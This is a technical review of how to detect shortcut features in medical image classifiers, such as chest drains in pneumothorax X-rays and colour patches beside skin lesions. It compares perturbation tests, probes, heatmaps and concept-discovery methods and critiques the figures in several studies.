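# Detecting shortcut features in image classifiers by changing features and measuring the response

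## Shortcuts and what a perturbation test measures

An image classifier takes a picture and scores how strongly the picture belongs to a category, such as chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung. By training on thousands of examples, it learns to rely on whatever features separate the categories in those examples, including features that merely accompany a category. A classifier that predicts from one of these accompanying features takes a shortcut, and it fails on images where only one of the two is present, the feature or the category. Perturbation tests check for shortcuts by changing only the suspected feature in an image and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

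The standard medical example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors commonly insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*). A pneumothorax occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The drain is plainly visible on an X-ray, and hospitals keep taking X-rays after treatment, so many images labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain. In the Munich hospital cohort of Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*), 75% of the images with a collapse on one side contained a drain, compared with 13% of the images without a collapse. A classifier can score well on such data by detecting the drain, but it would be of little use, because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and the dangerous cases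 are the untreated ones.

### The drain studies

The label is the answer recorded for an image, here pneumothorax or no pneumothorax. The classifier score is the classifier's output, usually between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean stronger evidence of disease. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A concept is any feature a person can name, such as a drain, a pacemaker or an age above 60. A shortcut feature is a concept that predicts the label in the available data but that the classifier is not meant to use.

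Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the drain shortcut by reviewing a classifier's mistakes. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one, and 80% did. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without.

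In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with different data and annotators. They trained DenseNet-121, a common type of neural network, on subsets of CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. Each subset held 4,000 to 24,000 images, half of them with pneumothorax, and the team drew three subsets of each size to see how much the results varied. Two data science students without medical training marked drains in CheXpert images until they had found 300 pneumothoraces with drains. For a second public collection, NIH-CXR14, the team used a radiologist's drain annotations. The team then built three test sets of 600 images that differed only in which pneumothoraces they contained. None of the negative images had drains.

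| Test set | Positives with drain | Positives without drain | Negatives, no drain | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, NIH-CXR14 | AUROC of a pure drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| With drains | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Without drains | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The measured values are for training on 24,000 images. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical program that only detects drains, with ties counted as half. The real classifier falls between that program and one that ignores drains, because it still separates the classes when no drain is visible, but less well. More training data raised all the scores but barely narrowed the gap, which on CheXpert fell from 0.10 with 4,000 images to 0.08 with 24,000.

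### Correlation, encoding and reliance

"The classifier uses the drain" can stand for three different claims, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

The correlation between drains and pneumothorax is a property of the data and exists whether or not a classifier uses it. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested only for correlation. They trained networks to tell apart normal chest X-rays that differed only in an artificial change of sharpness or contrast, and then ran these networks on COVID-19 datasets. On one public dataset, COVIDx, the sharpness network separated COVID-positive from COVID-negative images with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID labels. On three other datasets, the values were between 0.45 and 0.56. A classifier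 trained on COVIDx could therefore use sharpness or contrast as a shortcut, but these results don't show whether a particular classifier does.

A classifier encodes a feature if someone can read that feature from its internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its score. Researchers usually test for encoding with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train on those numbers without changing the network. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, to follow the disease signal from layer to layer. A probe trained on drain labels would likewise show whether the encoder represents drains, but not whether the score depends on them. Suppose the final layer holds two numbers,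 one that tracks the collapse and one that tracks the drain, and the network computes the score from the collapse number alone. A probe will find the drain, but adding or removing a drain will not change the score.

Reliance means that the output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Only reliance is shortcut use.

A classifier can encode one feature while its output depends mostly on another, as Kina and Petersen (2026) show in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a classifier on X-rays selected so that 75% of the images with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the images without pneumothorax had no drain. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that broke it (pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without pneumothorax). They then rescaled the scores separately for images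 with and without drains, and the AUROC became 0.73 both on images that followed the pattern and on images that broke it. The rescaling used only the score and the drain status, so the original scores must have contained information about the lung, which the larger effect of the drain had masked. A probe for pneumothorax would presumably have found that information too, and an auditor who relied on the probe alone would have passed the classifier.

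### Why comparing groups of images does not settle reliance

The drain studies compare images with drains to images without them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that such a comparison may indicate shortcut learning but cannot confirm it, because the groups may differ in other ways.

Severity is an obvious possible explanation for better performance on images with drains. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, checked a commercial product against CT scans and found that it detected 97% of large pneumothoraces and 45% of small ones. Doctors can often leave small ones without a drain. If drains go to patients with larger collapses, a classifier that ignores drains will still do better on the images that contain them. A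 working drain can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because it removes air and makes the collapse smaller on later X-rays. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did not match their groups for size, so the gap they measured may overstate or understate the classifier's reliance on drains.

A difference in X-ray view could also hide reliance on the drain by making the images with drains harder to classify. Very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down, and Rueckel and colleagues chose such images partly because tubes are more common in them. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection software did worse on these images than on upright ones.

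Matching the groups helps rule out other explanations for a gap in performance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a gap between demographic groups may reflect the mix of cases, so it samples the same combinations of finding and label for every group. The Munich data come close to a matched comparison for drains. Every patient was lying down, and the share of one-sided pneumothoraces with a drain was similar for small, medium and large ones (between 72% and 78%), so neither view nor size can account for much of the gap. One of the algorithms that Rueckel and colleagues tested still had an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumothoraces without drains and 0.77 for those with them. Performance also fell as the share of drains among the negative images rose, which is what reliance on drains would produce. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports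 that classifier scores were higher in images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Among patients without one, the size of the collapse cannot explain the difference.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, and few people in the field would doubt the conclusion about the drain. But matching can control only for recorded features. Patients with drains are sicker and have other tubes and wires on the chest, and a classifier could be responding to any of these.

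Finding no gap in AUROC between images with and without a feature doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Pedersen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a smaller gap than in the older figures. But their group with drains contained 10,494 negative images as well as 1,692 positive ones. If a drain adds the same amount to every score, the order of positives and negatives within the group doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. A classifier that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. The annotations also had errors. Software supplied the drain labels for the negative images, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected by eye.

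### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

A perturbation test compares each image with an altered copy of itself, so that differences between patients drop out. Let *f* be the target classifier, the model under test, and *f*(*x*) its score for image *x*. The tester makes a second image *x*′ in which feature *j* has changed and nothing else has. An image of this kind, a version of a real image in which one chosen feature is different, is a counterfactual image. The effect of the feature on that image is

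*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*).

If *x* shows a collapsed lung with a drain and *x*′ shows the same collapsed lung without the drain, any difference in score is due to the drain. This holds only if the images are otherwise identical. An edit that also makes the lung look healthier will lower the score even if the classifier ignores the drain.

A heatmap is a colour overlay that marks the regions of an image most important for the output. The software in Nakamura and colleagues' study displays one that runs from blue to red. A heatmap may take less work than a perturbation test, but it doesn't identify which feature in a region matters. A drain often lies across the part of the chest where the collapse is, so a heatmap that marks that area may not show which of the two affected the output.

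Once the altered images exist, the tester can compare predictions or performance. Comparing predictions means averaging the difference above over many images. A signed average shows the direction of the effect, though rises and falls can cancel; an average of absolute differences avoids the cancelling but also counts every random wobble that the editing introduces. Neither needs a label, so an auditor can run the test on unlabelled images from a new hospital. Comparing performance means computing the AUROC, or another measure of accuracy, on the original images and again on the altered ones:

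AUROC(*f*(*x*), *y*) − AUROC(*f*(*x*′), *y*),

where *y* is the label. This needs correct labels, which are not a given in the large X-ray collections, where software extracted them from written reports.

A classifier's individual predictions can change even when its overall performance does not. Weng and colleagues trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which every positive image had a drain. They tested it on a balanced set, where drains were equally common in positive and negative images, then tested it again after removing the drain from every image that had one and adding one to every image that didn't. The AUROC was 0.65 both times, but the scores changed by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.03 for a classifier trained on balanced data. The altered set is also balanced, so relying on drains leads to errors about as often as before, and performance should stay about the same even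 when many individual predictions change.

Prediction change is the more direct measure of whether a classifier relies on a feature at all. Performance change measures how much of the classifier's success on a particular test set depends on the feature, which varies with how closely the feature and the label go together in that set. Neither measure shows whether the reliance is a fault. A classifier's score for a collapsed lung should change when the collapse itself changes, but it takes medical knowledge to decide that the score should not change with the presence of a chest drain.

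The hard part is making *x*′. In 2022, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues named adding and removing shortcuts as a next step, and asked which medical concepts an image generator such as Stable Diffusion could handle. There are now three ways to make the change. The simplest is to alter pixels directly, by covering the suspected region or pasting the feature into an image that lacks it. This works better for a ruler beside a skin lesion than for a drain that runs behind ribs. The second is to describe each test image by its concepts, shuffle one concept across the descriptions, and generate new images from the result, though correlations between concepts can distort the scores. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, often guided by text. The third is to edit a real image, again usually with a diffusion model, so that the drain disappears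 but the patient's anatomy stays the same.

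## Choosing which features to test

A perturbation test measures how a classifier responds to a change in a chosen feature. If an auditor removes drains and pacemakers from a set of X-rays and the scores stay the same, the classifier will pass the audit even if it relies on the hospital tag in the corner of the image. An audit can therefore find only shortcuts that involve the features the auditor chooses to test, and no method guarantees a complete list of these features. Auditors can build a list by investigating how the images came to look as they do and by running screening methods that may find features nobody thought of.

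### Where suspects come from

Treatments and devices are the obvious features to test first in chest X-rays. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues searched for them with DiffChest, a diffusion model with a built-in disease classifier, in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*. They altered X-rays without a given disease until the classifier scored them as diseased, and a radiologist noted what else had appeared. The additions included drains, catheters and the wires that close the breastbone after surgery. Three radiologists then looked for such features in real X-rays and found at least one treatment-related feature in 82% of the images with heart insufficiency, 42% of those with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 17% of those with pneumothorax. Each group had only 30 images, and without a count for patients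 who lack the disease, the figures don't show that the devices predict the label. The 17% is also far below the 75% with drains in the Munich cohort, so a list of features from one hospital needs to be checked before it is used at another.

Diseases that occur together are harder to identify consistently. An enlarged heart often comes with congested lungs, and a classifier for an enlarged heart may respond to the congestion. In the same study, the radiologists found an accompanying condition in 59% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, but they agreed less about these conditions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about treatment-related features such as devices (0.93).

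Features introduced by image acquisition are also worth testing. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives the example of pneumonia classifiers that relied on the metal tokens radiographers use to mark the left or right side of the body, in X-rays from different hospitals. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, image borders and background textures as other possible shortcuts. The X-ray view is another candidate. Where the image files record the view, hospital or scanner, an auditor can check whether these correlate with the labels before running the classifier.

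Age, sex and race differ from other possible shortcut features because they may not correspond to a visible object in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can predict sex from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. Age is also relevant to many diseases, so a classifier that responds to it isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut.

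An auditor can also work backwards from mistakes, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain shortcut.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap seems to solve the problem of the unlisted shortcut, because the auditor can simply look for coloured regions that have nothing to do with the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a classifier relied on the planted signal, they ran a perturbation test. They took images that the classifier had not assigned to the planted class *j*, added the signal, and measured

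P(class of *x*′ = *j* | class of *x* ≠ *j*),

where *x*′ is image *x* with the signal added. A classifier counted as reliant if more than 85% of the images switched to class *j*, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class.

The team then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for classifiers that relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for classifiers that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the two ranges overlapped. An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as proof of reliance would therefore raise many false alarms. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blur.

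If the test images lacked the tag, heatmaps could not mark it. Three of the four methods did produce rather different heatmaps for reliant and normal classifiers on such images, but an auditor with only one classifier cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all, but it has the same limitation because it also evaluates explanations by comparing classifiers that have learned a shortcut with classifiers that have not.

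Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which uses example images of a concept to find a matching direction in the network's internal representation, then checks whether the class score is sensitive to that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it missed the blur. Scores for other concepts did not reveal a signal that the team had not tested for.

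200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who didn't know about possible spurious signals gave a classifier that relied on such a signal a median rating of 3 when shown any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. Among participants warned about these signals, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

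A later experiment explains much of the problem with heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The classifier trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer correlated with the label. Yet five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the classifier had trained on. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had predicted the label in training or had merely been present.

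Classifiers trained without watermarks gave a watermark the most importance, and an edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier, produced similar maps. These results are hard to explain by supposing that a classifier uses an uninformative watermark to subtract it from the picture, which would justify some importance. A heatmap may highlight a drain because the drain has sharp, bright edges.

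Researchers have tried to make large numbers of heatmaps easier to search. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes clustering them so that images with unusual explanations stand out, though a person must still decide whether a cluster reflects a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises importance over named segments of the image and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. Both could save an auditor a lot of browsing, but they use the same kind of heatmap and so presumably share its bias towards conspicuous objects.

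### Probes of the internal representation

A probe needs a list of features to test, but the list can include features that no one can see. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 detection methods in one software package and benchmarked the 13 that work on a network's internal representations, or embeddings. Some are probes, and others look for clusters or for differences between groups. On artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods in that test to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss the weakest real signal, which only 5 methods flagged.

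On chest X-rays from CheXpert, 3 to 5 of the 10 remaining methods detected sex, depending on the network, and 3 or 4 detected age and race. The team calls this moderate agreement. Probes found sex easily but missed race, which other methods flagged. A negative result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. But the evidence for race is weak, because one of the methods that flagged most often also constantly gave false alarms on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and at least one of the chest X-ray networks produced longer embeddings.

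Even a clear detection establishes only encoding, as Cajas and colleagues themselves warn.

### Retraining with more or less of an attribute

A classifier may encode a feature without using it, so a tester can vary how strongly it encodes the feature and measure the effect on its errors. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave a disease classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they scaled the learning signal from this output, using positive values to make the shared part of the network encode age more strongly and negative values to make it encode age less. They trained 125 versions and measured how well a probe could read age from each one and how much its error rates varied with age. If error rates vary more with age in the versions that encode age more strongly, the method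 counts this as evidence of shortcut learning.

For pleural effusion, the correlation between the probe's error in years and the inequality was −0.22. A larger error means age is encoded less, so a negative correlation suggests a shortcut. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the team selected training images so that patients with effusion were 11 years older on average, and it was no longer statistically significant when the team balanced the ages.

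The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that how well a model encodes a feature is a poor guide to how much it relies on that feature. Among versions from which a probe could read age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the skewed data.

Correlation in the data was also a poor guide. In the original effusion data, patients with and without the disease differed in age by only three years, and the method still found a shortcut. In the data for a skin-disease classifier, acne patients were almost 19 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly and its performance was very unequal, but the test found no significant effect. That negative result deserves some caution, because the test's correlation for acne was −0.18, which narrowly missed significance and was close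 to the −0.22 that counted as a detection for effusion.

Brown and colleagues intervened on the encoding, which gives stronger evidence than a probe can. But their method tests a way of training rather than the particular classifier a hospital has bought, and it requires the training data. They also define a shortcut by its effect on fairness, so a classifier could rely on age without failing their test.

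### Automatic discovery from concept circuits

None of the methods so far finds and names an unlisted shortcut without a person's judgement. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They train a second network to reproduce the transformer's internal computations using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature ideally corresponds to a concept, and the learned weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another. They call the resulting graph a concept circuit.

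One way to find a shortcut is to pick the feature with the most influence on a class score and look at the features that feed into it. A feature with a large weight that is rarely active in images of the class is a suspected shortcut. This method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also identified. In a separate check, replacing the ten most important features of a class with their average values lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, from 0.60 to 0.22, while replacing random features did not lower it. The important features therefore affect the output as a group, but the check didn't test graffiti or bird feeders individually.

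The rule requires a set of images in which the shortcut seldom accompanies the class, which is a serious problem for hospital data. If three quarters of the pneumothorax images contain a drain, the drain feature will have a large weight and be active most of the time, and the method labels such features "causal". Chen and colleagues tested the method only on everyday photographs. They also acknowledge that a person must still interpret each feature and that the graphs don't fully capture cause and effect.

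Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated a similar search on chest X-rays. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into separate features, to identify spurious concepts in CheXpert. They then trained the classifier not to rely on those concepts. In a test with a confounded feature, accuracy on the worst-affected group reached its upper limit, which suggests that the search had found the right feature.

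Each screening result calls for a different next step:

| Screening method | What it establishes | Perturbation test to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing labels with recorded features | Correlation | Change the feature in the image and measure the score |
| Heatmap | None of the three; it suggests a location | Cover or remove the marked object |
| Probe or ShortKit-ML | Encoding | Edit the attribute in images of the same patient |
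| Retraining (Brown and colleagues) | Dependence on the encoded attribute across retrained versions | Edit the attribute and test the target classifier itself |
| Concept circuit | Encoding, with indirect evidence of reliance | Add or remove the object that the feature represents |

### How narrowly to define a feature

How broadly a feature is defined determines what the test changes, and a broad definition can hide a shortcut. CheXpert has a single label for all support devices, while the labels that Han and colleagues used distinguish catheters by the vein they enter. Suppose a drain raises a classifier's score by 0.30, other devices have no effect, and one device in ten is a drain. Removing one support device from each image would then lower the score by 0.03 on average, no more than the change Weng and colleagues measured for a classifier trained on balanced data. An auditor would probably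 dismiss such a small change, even though removing a drain lowers the score by 0.30.

A narrow definition can also hide a shortcut. If a classifier responds to any tube on the chest, and a patient has both a drain and a catheter, removing only the drain may leave the score unchanged. Removing only the catheter may do the same, so both features would pass. It makes sense to test tubes as a group as well as each type separately.

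The available labels often limit how narrowly a feature can be defined. An auditor must know which images contain a pacemaker to shuffle pacemakers across a test set. Checking that an edit has removed a pacemaker requires a concept classifier, a separate model that detects pacemakers and also needs labels for training. Researchers may be tempted to merge categories when groups are small. Cajas and colleagues combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients in MIMIC-CXR into one "non-White" group because there were too few images, and they note that this may hide patterns specific to one of the groups.

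Text-to-image models could supply missing examples. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used each of three models to generate 200 images for each of 41 everyday concepts, then compared them with real images. They caution that generated images may contain artefacts and often lack the variety of real data. Even with good examples, the hospital's own test images would still be unlabelled. If a visible object has no labels, it may be more practical to paste it into images that an auditor has checked by eye.

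## Covering, removing and pasting parts of an image

If the suspected feature is an object with a clear outline, such as a pacemaker or a ruler beside a mole, a tester can change it without an image generator. The tester marks the object's pixels, by hand or with segmentation software, and then covers them with a plain box, blurs them, or fills them with a plausible guess at what lies behind the object. The tester then measures how much the target classifier's score changes. In the reverse test, the tester cuts the object out of one image, pastes it into images that lack it, and records how their scores change. Both tests need only the classifier's scores, so a hospital could run them on a commercial product.

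Removing a feature can give very different results from pasting it in. Removing drains from X-rays of treated patients shows how much the classifier's correct predictions depend on drains, while pasting drains into X-rays of healthy lungs shows what errors to expect when a drain appears without a pneumothorax.

### Why a plain box can mislead

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trace the covering test to a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus, who systematically covered sections of an image with grey boxes. Nauta and colleagues explain that the test's main flaw is that the training images contained no grey boxes, so the score may change because of the box and not because of what it hides. A classifier that ignores pacemakers could still give a lower score when a grey box covers one, and the tester would wrongly conclude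 that the classifier relies on them. Blurring has the same flaw if the training images were sharp, and it leaves the pacemaker visible as a bright blob in the usual place.

One remedy is inpainting, in which a neural network fills the gap with pixels that fit the surroundings. Another is a control patch: the tester covers an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, where there is nothing suspicious. Let *x*ₛ be the image with the suspected region covered and *x*꜀ the image with the control region covered. The corrected effect is

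[*f*(*x*ₛ) − *f*(*x*)] − [*f*(*x*꜀) − *f*(*x*)] = *f*(*x*ₛ) − *f*(*x*꜀).

The original score cancels, which leaves a comparison between two images that both contain a box. This comparison assumes that a box has the same effect in both places, which is doubtful if one box hides lung and the other hides empty background. Averaging over several control positions is safer.

A pasting test needs a control object that is about as large and conspicuous as the suspected shortcut but has no link to the label. Ideally, the control appears equally often in both classes of the training data. An object that never appears in the training data also has no link to the label, but pasting it in may change the classifier's output simply because the object is unfamiliar.

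### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard neural network, to detect skin cancer in photographs from the public ISIC archive. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, and classified an image as malignant if the network gave it a probability of malignancy above 0.4. Coloured calibration patches, which are oval colour charts near the edge of the picture, appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

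To remove the patches, the team outlined them by their difference in colour from skin and filled the outlined areas with an inpainting network. The network was pretrained on photographs of celebrity faces, and the team fine-tuned it on skin images without patches. The outlines sometimes missed part of a patch, and the network could have used the leftover pixels to rebuild it, so the team enlarged every outline before filling. For the pasting test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into the 492 malignant test images. They discarded the images where the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361.

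They also filled in the patches throughout the training set and trained a second classifier on the result.

| Change to the test images | Classifier | Average absolute change in score | Predictions that flipped | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Original | 0.268 | 21.1% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Patch removed from benign images | Retrained | 0.044 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
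| Patch pasted into malignant images | Original | 0.462 | 69.5% | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| Patch pasted into malignant images | Retrained | 0.206 | 33.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Removing the patch raised the original classifier's malignancy score for 99.7% of the benign images, but only about a fifth of them crossed the threshold of 0.4. Most had started near zero, and the average rise was too small to bring them that far. The patches may also accompany lesions that are easier to recognise as benign. With their patches removed, 78.8% of these images were still classified correctly, compared with 53.7% of the benign images that never had a patch. A flip rate depends on both the starting scores and the size of the change, so a tester should report both.

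The 69.5% must be a share of all 361 images, because the proportion classified correctly fell by exactly 69.5 percentage points. The team describes it as a share of the malignant images that the classifier initially classified correctly, but the prediction flipped for about 78% of those.

As a control, the team inpainted random ovals in images without patches, and most scores barely changed. Those that did change tended to move towards benign, whereas removing a patch moved scores towards malignant, so the inpainting itself can't explain the effect of removal. Some of the largest drops occurred where the inpainting covered part of the lesion, and a few occurred where it erased ruler markings. These markings are more common beside malignant lesions, so they may be another shortcut.

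For the pasting test, the team filled the area that each patch had covered. Filling it did not lower the malignancy score by a comparable amount, so the drop from pasting was not caused by losing the skin underneath.

The retrained classifier was trained without patches, so it could not have learned to link them with benign lesions, yet a pasted patch still flipped a third of its predictions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions became unreliable because patches were so unlike its training images. The difference between the two classifiers' flip rates, 69.5% and 33.5%, does not isolate the shortcut's effect, because the original classifier was trained on images with patches and may not have been disturbed by them in the same way.

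### What a neutral patch allows a tester to conclude

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 images as malignant. Pasting a coloured patch onto each image changes 70 of the predictions to benign, while pasting a neutral, skin-toned patch of the same size and shape in the same position changes 10.

The coloured and neutral patches hide the same skin, so the 10 flips with the neutral patch estimate the effect of pasting in general. The tester may attribute the difference of 60 percentage points to the colour. Without the neutral patch, the tester would have attributed all 70 points to the colour.

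A net difference of 60 doesn't mean that exactly 60 images flipped because of the colour. If the coloured patch also flipped the 10 images that the neutral patch flipped, then 60 flipped only with the coloured patch. If it flipped none of those 10, then 70 flipped only with the coloured patch and 10 only with the neutral one. The tester needs the paired results for each image to know which case applies.

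An effect of colour also does not prove that the classifier learned to link coloured patches with benign lesions, because any vivid object might disturb it. Suppose the tester also pastes an equally vivid sticker that was equally common in both classes during training, and it flips 25 images. Then vividness alone could account for 15 of the 60 points, and the other 45 are better evidence of a shortcut.

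### Finding the patches from generated descriptions

Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches in advance. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) generated a list of visual concepts without naming any artefacts, and the list included the patches. They used a vision-language model, which writes text about images, to produce 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image. The image-text model CLIP scored how much better each description fitted its own image than other images, and they then trained the vision-language model to make the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. They did this training on nature photographs and applied the model unchanged to 29,967 ISIC images, where its output included "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture".

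The next step, choosing which concepts to act on, did use labels. Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of similar concepts by how well each group identified images from an ISIC collection known to contain patches, and kept the top ten. An auditor without such labels would have to pick the suspicious concepts by eye, which seems feasible for a sticker in a photograph of skin.

The team used these concepts to flag and remove 6,463 training images, then retrained the classifier. Of the flagged images, 95.5% came from the patch collection (precision), and 83.4% of that collection was flagged (recall). Pasting a patch onto malignant images that the classifier had initially got right caused errors on 74.9% of them before the removal and 59.9% after retraining. The starting rate is close to the 78% calculated on the same basis from Nauta and colleagues' figures, although this classifier was much simpler,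 a logistic regression on the similarity between each image and each concept.

Most of the errors therefore remained. The precision and recall imply that about 1,200 images from the patch collection, all benign, stayed in the training data, so the classifier could still learn the shortcut from them. Xiang and colleagues report no test with a neutral patch, so it is impossible to say how much of the 59.9% is due to the shortcut. The shortcut could account for much less than the full figure, because Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier had an error rate of roughly 40%, measured this way, after training without any visible patches.

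### Altering the frame around the lungs

In a chest X-ray, a tester can cover everything outside the lungs at once. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) lists bones, pacemakers and ECG wires among the features outside the lungs that might influence a COVID-19 classifier, and uses heatmaps to argue that the area outside the lungs should be removed. A covering test would be better evidence if it covers the right images at the right stage.

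*Mask of truth* (2024) compares classifiers for five chest findings, including pneumothorax, under different combinations of masks in training and testing. The masks vary in size and cover either the lungs or everything except the lungs. If a classifier trained and tested with the lungs covered beats chance, the rest of the image must predict the label, but this doesn't show that a classifier trained on complete images relies on those areas. Testing that requires covering part of the test images, and the classifier has not seen the black shape of the mask in training. The size of the mask also matters, because a mask cut exactly to the lungs leaves the border of the heart visible, and with it the main sign of an enlarged heart.

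*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that loosely masking the surroundings made no significant difference to the average AUROC of ResNet50, another common network. A classifier can evidently do about as well without most of the surroundings. This doesn't show whether the classifier trained on complete images relies on them, since it may use a shortcut even when the lungs contain enough information.

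In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (June 2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues come closest to defining the right test. They use "framing sensitivity" for a change in the prediction when the surroundings change but the evidence in the lungs does not. They propose altering the background and measuring how stable the predictions are, but they report results only for other measures. After they trained DenseNet-121 to keep its heatmaps within the lungs, the share of predictions that flipped under small rotations fell from 0.118 to 0.098. But a rotation moves the lungs along with the frame, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 0.325 to 0.270, but the training directly encouraged this, so it could have happened without the output depending less on the background.

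Their August follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), does alter the images, but within the lungs. The team blurred the lungs to weaken texture, shuffled 16 tiles to disrupt shape, and halved the brightness. The framing score is again based on heatmaps, this time on the share inside the lungs. It rose from 0.904 to 0.936 for DenseNet-121, but the team calls a lower score better in one place and a higher score better in another.

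The two papers also report heatmap results that are hard to reconcile. Both print the same table of right and wrong predictions for DenseNet-121 before the special training, and both use the same formula for the share of the heatmap inside the lungs, but that share is 0.675 in the June paper and 0.904 in the August paper. Neither figure deserves much weight until someone explains the difference.

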